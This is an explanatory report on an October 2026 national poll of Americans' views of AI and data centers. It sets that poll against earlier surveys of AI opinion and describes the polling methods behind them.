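# The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 on Americans' views of AI

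## What the poll is and what a reader needs to know

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 is a national survey of 2,545 US adults, in which 57% called artificial intelligence (AI) bad for society and 42% called it good. About two-thirds opposed building new data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. ABC News published the AI results on October 21, 2026, in Emily Guskin's article *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

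ABC News is the news division of an American television network, The Washington Post is a daily newspaper, and Ipsos is an international market-research company. All three put their names to the poll. Ipsos (2026) reported that it did the sampling, fieldwork and data processing, and that the interviews, which were questionnaires people filled in online, took place from October 9 to 13. The three organizations had also shared the cost of an April 2026 poll in the same series, according to the notes on method published with its results (Ipsos, 2026).

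AI was one subject among many in a long pre-election questionnaire. ABC News' *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026), published three days earlier, on October 18, covered the first results, which concerned the coming congressional elections, President Donald Trump's standing and the cost of living. Likely voters preferred Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 52% to 44%. Among all adults, 72% thought the country was heading in the wrong direction and 75% rated the economy negatively. The same unhappy public answered the AI questions. This matters most for the question about Trump, because someone who disapproves of him in general will probably disapprove of his handling of AI too, whatever they know about his AI policy.

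The table gives four headline results from ABC's article of October 21, which WOND Radio (2026), a New Jersey station, also carried.

| Subject | Larger share of US adults | Smaller share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 57% bad | 42% good |
| Trump's handling of AI | Two-thirds disapprove | 30% approve |
| Federal regulation of AI | Two-thirds say the government is not doing enough | 22% say it is doing about the right amount |
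| New data centers in the US | 66% oppose | 30% support |

On regulation, about one in ten respondents gave neither of the answers shown. On the other three subjects, nearly everyone gave one of the two answers.

### Samples, margins and toplines

Ipsos questioned roughly one American adult in 100,000. Whether their answers represent those of all adults depends on how Ipsos found them. In a probability-based sample, the pollster picks people at random, and each member of the population has a known chance of selection. The cheaper alternative is to take volunteers, such as people who sign up on a website to answer surveys for rewards. *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025) ruled out samples made up wholly of volunteers as neither valid nor reliable enough for the network. The choice matters in a poll about AI because people who volunteer for online surveys may well be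 more comfortable with computers than the average adult. Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel, a standing panel that it recruits by randomly selecting home addresses. It gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who have none.

Random selection also lets pollsters work out how far chance alone may have moved a result. This range is the margin of sampling error. For the full October sample it is plus or minus 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In other words, if Ipsos drew a great many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 of them would give a figure within 2 points of the one that questioning every adult would give. Langer's standard formula, in which *n* is the number of respondents, is:

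margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

The 0.25 stands for an evenly split answer (0.5 × 0.5), which has the largest sampling error. With 2,545 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 1.94 points. Pollsters then widen the margin to allow for weighting, which makes some respondents count more than others so that the sample matches the population. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the results. The April poll had a design effect of 1.07, which widens a margin by about 3%. Applying the same design effect to the October poll raises its margin from 1.94 to 2.0 points.

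Several questions, including which party people trust more to handle AI, went to only a random half of the respondents. The margin of error for those questions is 2.8 points.

The margin of error on the gap between two answers to the same question is about twice the margin on each answer, because a respondent who switches from "good" to "bad" lowers one figure and raises the other. The margin on the gap is about 4 points for the full sample and nearly 6 for a half sample. The gap between adults who called AI bad for society and those who called it good was 15 points, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in drawing the sample.

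The margin covers no other source of error. Langer mentions question wording, question order and gaps in a sample's coverage as other reasons why polls differ, and no formula can measure their effects. To judge the wording, a reader needs the topline, the document that gives a poll's exact questions and overall results. It also shows how many people skipped each question and gives earlier results for questions the pollsters have asked before. A topline contains little about groups within the population, so pollsters also publish crosstabs, which are tables with a column for each group. The crosstabs of the February 2026 poll in this series, from Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026), have columns for sex, age, education, income, region, religion and party, among others.

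### Voters and party groups

The AI figures describe all US adults, including those who cannot or do not vote. Most of the election figures describe narrower groups, such as registered voters. These are people who have signed up to vote, which almost every state requires before a citizen can cast a ballot. The October sample included 2,032 registered voters, about 80% of the respondents.

Likely voters are harder to identify because nobody knows in advance who will turn out. Langer describes actual voters as an unknown population that exists only on or shortly before Election Day. Pollsters estimate who will vote from factors such as age, past voting, stated intention to vote and attention to the race. For the October poll, Ipsos gave every registered voter a probability of voting. To use invented numbers, someone with a probability of 0.9 would count three times as much as someone with 0.3.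 The adjustment made little difference in the House race, where Democrats led by 8 points among both registered and likely voters.

Party labels are based on whether respondents call themselves Democrats, Republicans, independents or something else. Most independents lean toward one of the two parties. When Ipsos weighted the April poll, it set Democrats at 28% of adults, Republicans at 30% and everyone else at 42%. The 42% included 19% who leaned Democratic, 15% who leaned Republican and 8% who declined to lean either way.

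Counting leaners, the independents who lean toward a party, as members of that party can change a result. In the February crosstabs, 85% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but the figure was 78% when Republican leaners were included. ABC's article on AI gives separate figures for Democrats, independents and Republicans, so its figures for independents presumably include the leaners.

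ABC also divides Republicans into MAGA Republicans, who say they belong to Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, and those who don't. The question in April was "Would you describe yourself as a supporter of the MAGA movement, or not?" In October, about 6 in 10 Republicans were MAGA supporters.

If Republicans again made up about 30% of the sample, as they did in April, only around 300 respondents were Republicans outside the MAGA movement. The margin of error for this group would be close to 6 points, or about 8 on questions Ipsos asked only half the sample.

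### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that run online services such as e-mail, video and banking and, increasingly, AI. Data centers existed long before chatbots, but AI adds to the need for them. Training a model can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The model then needs more computing every time someone uses it, and a job that takes it hours needs far more than a short answer does. Larger models, more users and longer jobs all raise the demand for chips, which need buildings with a lot of electricity and cooling.

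People who live near AI data centers notice the effects on electricity first. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), links the spread of these centers in rural areas with higher energy demand, higher utility costs and worries about the reliability of supply. The main objections Americans gave in a Quinnipiac University poll in spring 2026 were electricity costs, noise and the use of water, which many data centers need for cooling, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

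Respondents can therefore oppose new data centers without opposing AI. A person who uses a chatbot every day may still object to a large building near their home that uses a lot of water. It is also possible to dislike AI and have no view on where data centers are built.

### What was at stake in the midterms

Ipsos finished its interviews three weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term, so the presidency is not on the ballot. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 senators. In 2026, most states also elected a governor.

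Trump's party, the Republicans, controlled both chambers of Congress going into the election. The Jerusalem Post's *Poll shows support for Republicans falling ahead of midterms* reported that Democrats hoped to win both. A party that controls even one chamber can block the president's bills and investigate his administration, but it cannot make law alone, because both chambers must pass a bill and the president can veto it.

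In the October poll, 59% of all adults wanted Democrats to control the next Congress "to act as a check on Trump", and 35% wanted Republicans to control it to support his agenda. In September 2025 the split was 53% to 42%. National figures like these are only a rough guide to the election outcome, since each House seat depends on the vote in a single district.

The election affected who would write any new federal AI law and how much resistance the president would meet on AI policy. Trump had strongly backed data centers, arguing that they can enrich communities and help the United States defeat China in AI. As early as March, The Star called data center construction one of the most potent AI-related battles of the midterm campaign. State and local officials, who grant permits and regulate electricity, hold much of the power over any single site, so the races for governor also mattered to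 data center builders and their opponents.

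## How American opinion of AI changed from 2025 to the summer of 2026

In the year and a half before the October poll, more Americans began using AI and more came to view it negatively. Opinion had been improving slightly before that, but the improvement had stopped by the end of 2025. Fox News asked registered voters in April 2023 and again in June 2025 whether AI was good or bad for society. The share answering "good" rose from 38% to 43%, while the share answering "bad" went from 46% to 47%. Daron Shaw, a Republican pollster who helps run the Fox surveys, saw a slight increase in comfort as people got used to the technology.

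The two strongest polling series on Americans' general opinion of AI, one from Quinnipiac University and one from Bentley University and Gallup, both show it worsening between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the date of their latest polls. Both use randomly selected samples. Few pollsters have asked the same question of the same kind of sample more than once, which is necessary to measure such a change.

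### More harm than good in daily life

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac University asked 1,562 adults from April 3 to 7, 2025, whether AI would do "more good than harm" or "more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. In that poll, 44% expected more harm, 38% expected more good and 18% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac put the same question to 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 55% expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 11% gave no opinion. In both polls, live interviewers called random landline and cellphone numbers.

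The 11-point rise in pessimism is well outside the margin of error. The margin on a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Quinnipiac gave a margin of 3.3 points for 2026, which includes the design effect, and 2.5 points for 2025, which apparently doesn't. If the design effect widened both margins by the same proportion, the 2025 margin would be about 3.1 points and the margin on the change about 4.5. The 4-point fall in the share expecting more good could therefore be chance. The 7-point fall in the share with no opinion probably isn't, so part of the growth in pessimism may have come from people who were undecided in 2025.

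Opinion of AI worsened most in several groups that had been relatively favorable. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

| Group | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 55% | +18 |
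| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% | +11 |
| White-collar workers | 36% | 50% | +14 |
| Blue-collar workers | 54% | 59% | +5 |
| Feel they know a great deal about AI | 31% | 54% | +23 |
| Feel they know hardly anything about AI | 51% | 61% | +10 |

In 2025, Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and those with higher incomes saw it as a benefit. A year later, households earning $100,000 to $200,000 were about as pessimistic as those earning half as much. Figures for groups have wide margins of error. Fewer than 200 respondents in each poll felt they knew a great deal about AI, so the margin of error on their 23-point change is roughly 13 points, though the change is still unlikely to be due to chance.

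The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The health results are not directly comparable because Quinnipiac changed the subject of the question. In 2025, 24% expected more harm than good from AI in "medical advances", and in 2026, 45% expected it in "health care", which can bring to mind insurance claims and doctors' appointments as well as new treatments.

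### The turn among young adults

Bentley University and Gallup survey Americans each spring about the role of business. Gallup interviewed 3,007 adults from May 5 to 12, 2025 (Gallup, 2025), and 3,270 from May 4 to 11, 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Respondents come from a standing panel that Gallup recruits through random telephone dialing and address sampling (PR Newswire, 2024).

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share who believed AI does more harm than good at 39%, up from 31% a year earlier. The share who said it does equal amounts of both fell from 57% to 52%, and only 9% said it does more good than harm. The "equal amounts" option lets respondents avoid taking a side, which is one reason Gallup's harm figures are lower than Quinnipiac's. If the 2024 survey's design effect also applies to these two waves, the margin of error on the 8-point increase in the harm figure is about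 4 points.

The rise almost returned the harm figure to its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share seeing more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their figure rose by 6 points between 2023 and 2025 while the national figure fell by 9, so the national decline must have come from people aged 30 and over. Young adults went from being 10 points less likely than the public as a whole to see more harm than good in 2023 to 8 points more likely in 2026.

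Both Quinnipiac's and Bentley-Gallup's polls show young adults turning against AI, but only Bentley-Gallup's show them turning faster than everyone else. Quinnipiac's harm figure for Generation Z, the adults born from 1997 on, rose from 42% to 55%, which brought them level with the public as a whole. The figure for Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980, rose slightly more, from 42% to 57%.

### Two other repeated questions

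A large part of the shift may have come in the second half of 2025. Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025) reports that from July to December of that year, the share of voters who thought AI was good for America fell from 48% to 41%, while the share who thought it was bad rose from 28% to 40%.

Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies treat workers, customers and communities, found that opinion moved the other way. It asked whether AI would be a net positive or a net negative for society within five years. The share of the public expecting a net positive rose from 58% in the fall of 2025 to 66% in January 2026 (Just Capital, 2026). It reached 70% in the third wave, from April 20 to 27, 2026, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). The Harris Poll, a commercial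 pollster, supplied the 1,000 adults for that wave.

This result is hard to reconcile with the others. In Just Capital's sample, 72% used AI in their personal lives, far more than the share of adults who told other pollsters that they used chatbots, though the two measures differ. A sample with too many AI users would probably be too favorable to AI. Just Capital describes its respondents as "aligned to population benchmarks", which does not establish that it chose them at random. The questionnaire also dealt at length with AI in business, and some respondents may have had the economy in mind when they judged AI's effect on society. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to help economic growth rose from 47% to 59%. Two random samples are stronger evidence than this series, but it does show that people can grow more hopeful about AI's economic benefits while general opinion of AI worsens.

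### Snapshots from Pew, NBC News and Fox News

Several large polls from the same months asked about AI in general, but there were no earlier results for the same questions, so the polls can't show how opinion was changing.

The largest poll was from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 5,119 adults on Pew's randomly recruited panel, surveyed between February 17 and 23, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected it to be positive, 40% negative and 31% equally positive and negative, while 13% were unsure. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative.

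Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, at 48%, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The share expecting a positive effect hardly varied with age, at 14% of the youngest group and 15% of the oldest. Older people were more often unsure. Women were more pessimistic than men, with 43% expecting a negative effect and 11% a positive one, compared with 36% and 22% of men.

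Pew did repeat some questions about confidence. The share of adults with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in August 2024 to 67%. It fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, including people who lean toward each party. The most likely reason is that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two polls. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

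A few days after Pew finished, NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters by telephone and online from February 27 to March 3, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated a list of people, groups and subjects on a five-step scale with "neutral" in the middle. AI got positive ratings from 26% and negative ratings from 46%. Fortune (2026) noted that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) reported that, on a separate question, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The Washington Times (2026) gave the same figures but wrote of "costs" instead of risks. It also reported that negative ratings outnumbered positive ones by more than 40 points among voters aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favorable.

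Fox News polled voters about AI twice more after June 2025, each time with about 1,000 registered voters and a margin of error of 3 points. In its poll of November 14 to 17, 2025, 37% called AI a good thing for society in general and 50% called it good for their daily lives (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*). The 37% is 6 points below the June result, but the two questions are not strictly the same, because in November society was one of several items, including mental health and careers.

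In its next poll, from April 17 to 20, 2026, Fox News asked whether people had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of AI, and 43% said favorable and 54% unfavorable. This question differed from the one asked in June 2025 and November, so the 43% doesn't show whether opinion had recovered since November or stayed the same since June 2025. Fox also asked whether AI helped or hurt particular things. Voters were most negative about its effect on privacy (63% said it hurt and 13% said it helped) and job creation (56% and 21%). Views of its effect on their own lives were nearly balanced, with 30% saying it hurt and 26% saying it helped.

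### Why use and disapproval rose together

Use of AI grew quickly while opinion worsened. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. Between the two surveys, Gottfried and colleagues changed the question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The new wording is unlikely to have caused the increase, because someone who had tried a chatbot once and given up would probably have said yes to the old question and no to the new one. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in less than a year.

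People who use AI think better of it than those who don't, so one might expect wider use to have improved its reputation. In Quinnipiac University's 2025 poll, 74% of people who used AI tools very often expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 20% of those who never used them. Pollsters have often assumed that people become more comfortable with AI as they become familiar with it. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, suggested familiarity as a reason younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs.

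The figures over time do not support that assumption. Gallup found that 70% of Americans felt somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, yet opinion of AI got worse. Quinnipiac's tables also suggest that users changed their minds. In 2025, 33% of adults had never used AI tools, and 57% of that group expected AI to do more harm than good. Since 44% of all adults expected more harm, the figure among users must have been about 38%. In 2026, 27% of adults had never used AI, and 55% of all adults expected more harm. If the figure among non-users was still 57%, the figure among users must have risen to about 54%. Even if the figure among non-users had jumped to 75%, it would have been about 48% among users. The calculation is rough, partly because Quinnipiac identified non-users a little differently in the two polls, but the overall change is hard to explain without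 a large shift among users.

Some of that shift may reflect who the users were. People who took up AI late may have done so because an employer expected it or because a search engine showed it to them. Many users in Pew's survey were lukewarm about chatbots: 36% enjoyed them a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% enjoyed them not too much or not at all. None of these surveys compared new users with earlier ones, so this explanation is untested.

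The best-documented change is the growing fear of job losses. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of adults who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and among Generation Z it rose from 61% to 81%. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said young people's fluency with AI and their optimism about it were moving in opposite directions. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026.

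This evidence is only about timing, and the published results do not show whether the people who became worried about jobs are the same people who turned against AI. Some evidence also suggests that jobs were not the main cause. When Fox News asked voters in June 2025 for their first reaction to AI, only 3% mentioned the threat to jobs, while 15% expressed fear and another 15% distrust. In all three waves of Just Capital's surveys, about 58% of the public expected higher unemployment.

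A second well-supported explanation is that people judge a tool's usefulness to them separately from its effect on the country. Among the chatbot users in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 61% thought chatbots helped their productivity and 9% thought chatbots hurt it. A worker can save an hour a day with a chatbot and still expect other people to lose their jobs to AI. This explains how the same person can use AI and disapprove of it, but it explains the rise in disapproval less well, because answers to Quinnipiac's question about people's own daily lives also became more negative.

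Distrust also cannot by itself explain the 11-point change, because it hardly changed over the year. In Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, compared with 75% a year earlier. Such low trust is consistent with Jaiswal's argument that Americans were adopting AI with "deep hesitation, not deep trust".

In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems, offered two reasons for young people's hostility. One was fear that companies would use AI in place of people. The other was the electricity and water that data centers consume, together with young people's greater concern for the environment. The job figures fit his first reason, but there is little evidence for the second. About a third of the public expected AI to harm the environment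 in each of Just Capital's three waves, but that figure covers all ages, and concern may have grown among the young without changing it much.

People also encounter AI that they did not choose to use. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey had seen ads in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. It also reports that 49% viewed businesses' use of AI to create ads negatively, with young adults the most critical. This irritation could grow as AI spreads, even among people who find chatbots useful. Without comparable figures from 2025, it is unclear how much it contributed to the change in opinion.

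## How data centers became unpopular, 2025 to September 2026

Opinion of data centers changed much faster than opinion of AI. In August 2025, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether they would accept a data center near their home. A year later, three-quarters opposed one.

### From divided to opposed

The clearest record comes from polls for Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate. Its pollster, Embold Research, texts registered voters a link to a questionnaire. In August 2025, 43% said they would support a data center near them and 42% said they would oppose one, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%.

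Embold also asked this question in February and August 2026 and found opposition at 51% and 75%, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose by 9 points in the six months to February, by 20 in the next three months and by 4 in the three months after that. From August 2025 to August 2026, the share who would strongly support a local data center fell from 13% to 4%.

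Support for building data centers elsewhere in the country had started to fall earlier. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* put it at 65% of voters in March 2025, with 14% opposed. By December, support had fallen to 45% and opposition had risen to 42%.

Many people still had no opinion that winter. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported on a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Navigator Research, a project that advises progressive groups. In that poll, 36% favored a data center in their own community, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about new data centers. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) described a January 2026 poll for Politico, in which 37% favored a data center within three miles of their home, 28% opposed it and 36% took neither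 side. Roughly a quarter of respondents didn't know what a data center was or were wrong about its main function, including some who thought it was a place where the public could play virtual reality games.

Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey conducted from March 2 to 18, 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed building one locally (48% strongly and 23% somewhat), while about a quarter were in favor. Gallup worded the question to match one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that opposition has never exceeded 63% in Gallup's polls.

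The jump from 28% in January to 71% in March exaggerates how fast people changed their minds. Over a third of Politico's respondents took the middle option, while nearly all of Gallup's chose a side. The samples also differed. Heatmap's series is a better guide to the speed of the change because the same pollster asked the same question each time.

### The two Annenberg surveys

The best evidence on how views of data centers relate to views of AI comes from two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The published results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cover 1,330 adults surveyed from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and 1,320 from June 16 to July 19. Both samples came from a randomly recruited panel, and 1,241 people took part both times. The margin of error for the summer survey was 3.5 percentage points.

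Opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 49% to 61%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 7 to 17 points. All of the increase came from strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%. Support fell from 21% to 14%, and the share who neither supported nor opposed new data centers fell from 30% to 25%.

Annenberg's spring figure of 49% was lower than Gallup's 71% from the same weeks almost entirely because Annenberg's survey offered a middle option. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's.

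Because a rise between two surveys can come from differences in who answered, the center also measured the change among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Their opposition rose by 12.5 points. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States in the next 10 years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

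The table shows the results by group. Light users had used AI between once and "a few times" in the past month, and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day.

| Group | Oppose local data centers, Feb.–Mar. | Oppose local data centers, June–July | Expect negative impact from AI, Feb.–Mar. | Expect negative impact from AI, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 61% | 42% | 39% |
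| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 45% | 41% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 42% | 46% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 38% | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 58% | 70% | 53% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 57% | 32% | 30% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 53% | 64% | 46% | 54% |
| Light users | 48% | 60% | 47% | 40% |
| Heavy users | 48% | 60% | 34% | 29% |

Republicans' views shifted at least as much as Democrats' did. The figures for independents are less reliable because each survey included only about 160 of them, which gives a margin of error of around 10 points.

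Dislike of AI did not grow, so it cannot explain the rise in opposition to data centers. The summer survey also found that heavy AI users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact, but only 4 points less likely to oppose a local data center. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, political scientist Matt Levendusky said that heavy users' optimism about AI disappears when they are asked about privacy, jobs or a nearby data center.

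Dislike of AI may still account for some of the opposition that already existed. In Navigator's December poll, people with a favorable view of AI supported a local data center by 52% to 21%, a far wider margin than among the general public. A University of Virginia experiment that compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills also suggests a connection. The researchers concluded that people judge data centers by their view of the AI industry as a whole, but judge the other three on their own pros and cons, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

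A Harvard survey from November 2025 led to the opposite conclusion. Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who designed it, said Americans judged data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that data centers scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57.

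Both findings may have been right at the time. A steady dislike of AI could have turned into opposition to data centers as more people learned what the new buildings were for. That would not explain why heavy users are nearly as opposed as everyone else, unless many of them like the tools but distrust the companies behind them. Annenberg did not ask about the companies.

### Why people object

Electricity prices are the most widely shared worry. Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people for Reuters (2026) in early June, and 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. In the same poll, 57% said they would oppose a data center in their community, and 64% disagreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing.

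Bills are less prominent when people give their reasons in their own words. Gallup asked members of its panel an open-ended question in April, and half of those who opposed a local data center mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Higher utility bills came up in 15% of answers, according to Pluribus News. About one in five opponents mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a preference for other uses of the land. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

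The contrast comes partly from the method. A list of possible harms encourages people to agree with each one. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, asked about several harms and found nearly the same level of concern about each. Higher bills, deals made without public input, and subsidies of unknown cost each worried 77%. Water use worried 74% and industrial noise 73%. These figures show that unease is broad, but not which concern matters most.

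Ansolabehere compared people's beliefs about data centers with their support for them. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. The estimated link between price beliefs and support shrank by about half once he accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured. That result needs some caution, because someone who already dislikes a project will probably say that it would make the area worse to live in.

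In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). Americans also worried about data centers' effects on electricity prices, power outages and the water supply, and supported policies to regulate their development (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*).

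Disputes over land are moving to rural areas, where developers plan to build most new data centers. About 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 percentage points among rural voters.

In many of the interviews that accompanied these polls, people expressed distrust of the companies and of officials who negotiate with them. Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that decisions were "being made for the company, not for the community". Loren Smith, a retired Republican in Indiana, complained to Reuters about politicians' secrecy over tax breaks.

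Few opponents can know from experience what it is like to live near a data center. Fortune reported in June that only 8% of Americans know they live near one and another 15% think they might, although 38% live within five miles of one. In Politico's January poll, 53% of people within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city dwellers are more used to data centers. The January poll predates most of the rise in opposition, so people who live near data centers may have changed their minds since.

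### The evidence on household bills

Electricity prices rose 6.1% in the year to April 2026, nearly twice the rate of overall inflation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). But utilities were also replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, so the increase alone does not show that data centers were responsible.

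A data center can raise other customers' electricity bills by adding to demand, which pushes up the price of power when supply is short. It may also need new power lines, and regulators often let utilities spread that cost across all customers. But a data center can lower other customers' bills if it pays more toward the existing grid than it costs to serve, because they then have less of the grid to pay for.

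The strongest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, the power grid that covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved in seven PJM states in 2024 whose sole purpose was to connect private data centers. Together they cost about $4.3 billion. Utilities put more than 95% of that into general charges paid by all retail customers, according to NationofChange. Virginia's part was roughly $1.9 billion, or about $215 per resident, although utilities recover such spending over many years and businesses pay some of it. The $4.3 billion covers only projects approved in 2024 and excludes any effect of data centers on the price of power.

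The evidence that data centers have raised electricity prices is weaker for the country as a whole. A report co-written by Matthew DeCourcey of Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, found that data centers had not yet driven up prices nationally, though it linked them to higher prices in PJM. DeCourcey told Politico that voters' concerns might be misplaced, but he also saw a case for making technology companies pay more as data centers grow.

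Individual bills can be misleading. Geoff Doyle of Oneonta, New York, blamed data centers when his bill rose from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. He was comparing a mild month with a hot one, so air conditioning may explain much of the difference.

Even so, more than half of the voters in Heatmap's May poll held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. Mike Greenfield, the chief executive of Embold, told Pluribus News that the growth in opposition was "mostly about energy costs", whether or not people were right to make the connection. In Politico's poll, 48% of people who had been open to a local data center said they would oppose it if it added $25 to their monthly bill.

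### What the industry and its supporters answer

The industry's main argument is economic. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Pluribus News that the industry supports 5.5 million jobs and contributes $927 billion to the economy. He put its federal, state and local taxes at $204 billion in 2024. Gallup found that 55% of people in favor of a local data center mentioned jobs as a reason, and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

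It is hard to tell from national totals what one town would gain. A figure for jobs "supported" normally includes work at suppliers and other businesses, and most jobs at a new site end when construction does. Heatmap reported that when Google announced a $15 billion project in rural Missouri, the White House promoted it as a source of thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. States also give up revenue to attract data centers. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, cites estimated losses of $2.5 billion in a single year in Georgia, $1.6 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas.

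Levi says the industry is committed to paying for the electricity it uses. Large technology companies also signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" at the White House, promising not to pass higher costs on to households. The pledge is not binding, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame* points out, so its value depends on what companies and state regulators do.

Supporters in Washington also cite national security. The National Security Institute argues that American leadership in AI depends on data centers, and it counts more than $100 billion in projects that public opposition has stalled or blocked.

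The industry was slow to make its case to the public. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centers there had very active opponents and no visible defenders, and that one-sided information moves opinion more than a two-sided argument. This helps explain why opinion shifted so quickly among people who had heard little about data centers a few months earlier. By June the Data Center Coalition was running advertisements in at least eight states through America Connects, a nonprofit it had created. Opposition still rose slightly between Heatmap's May and August polls.

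### State and local moratoriums

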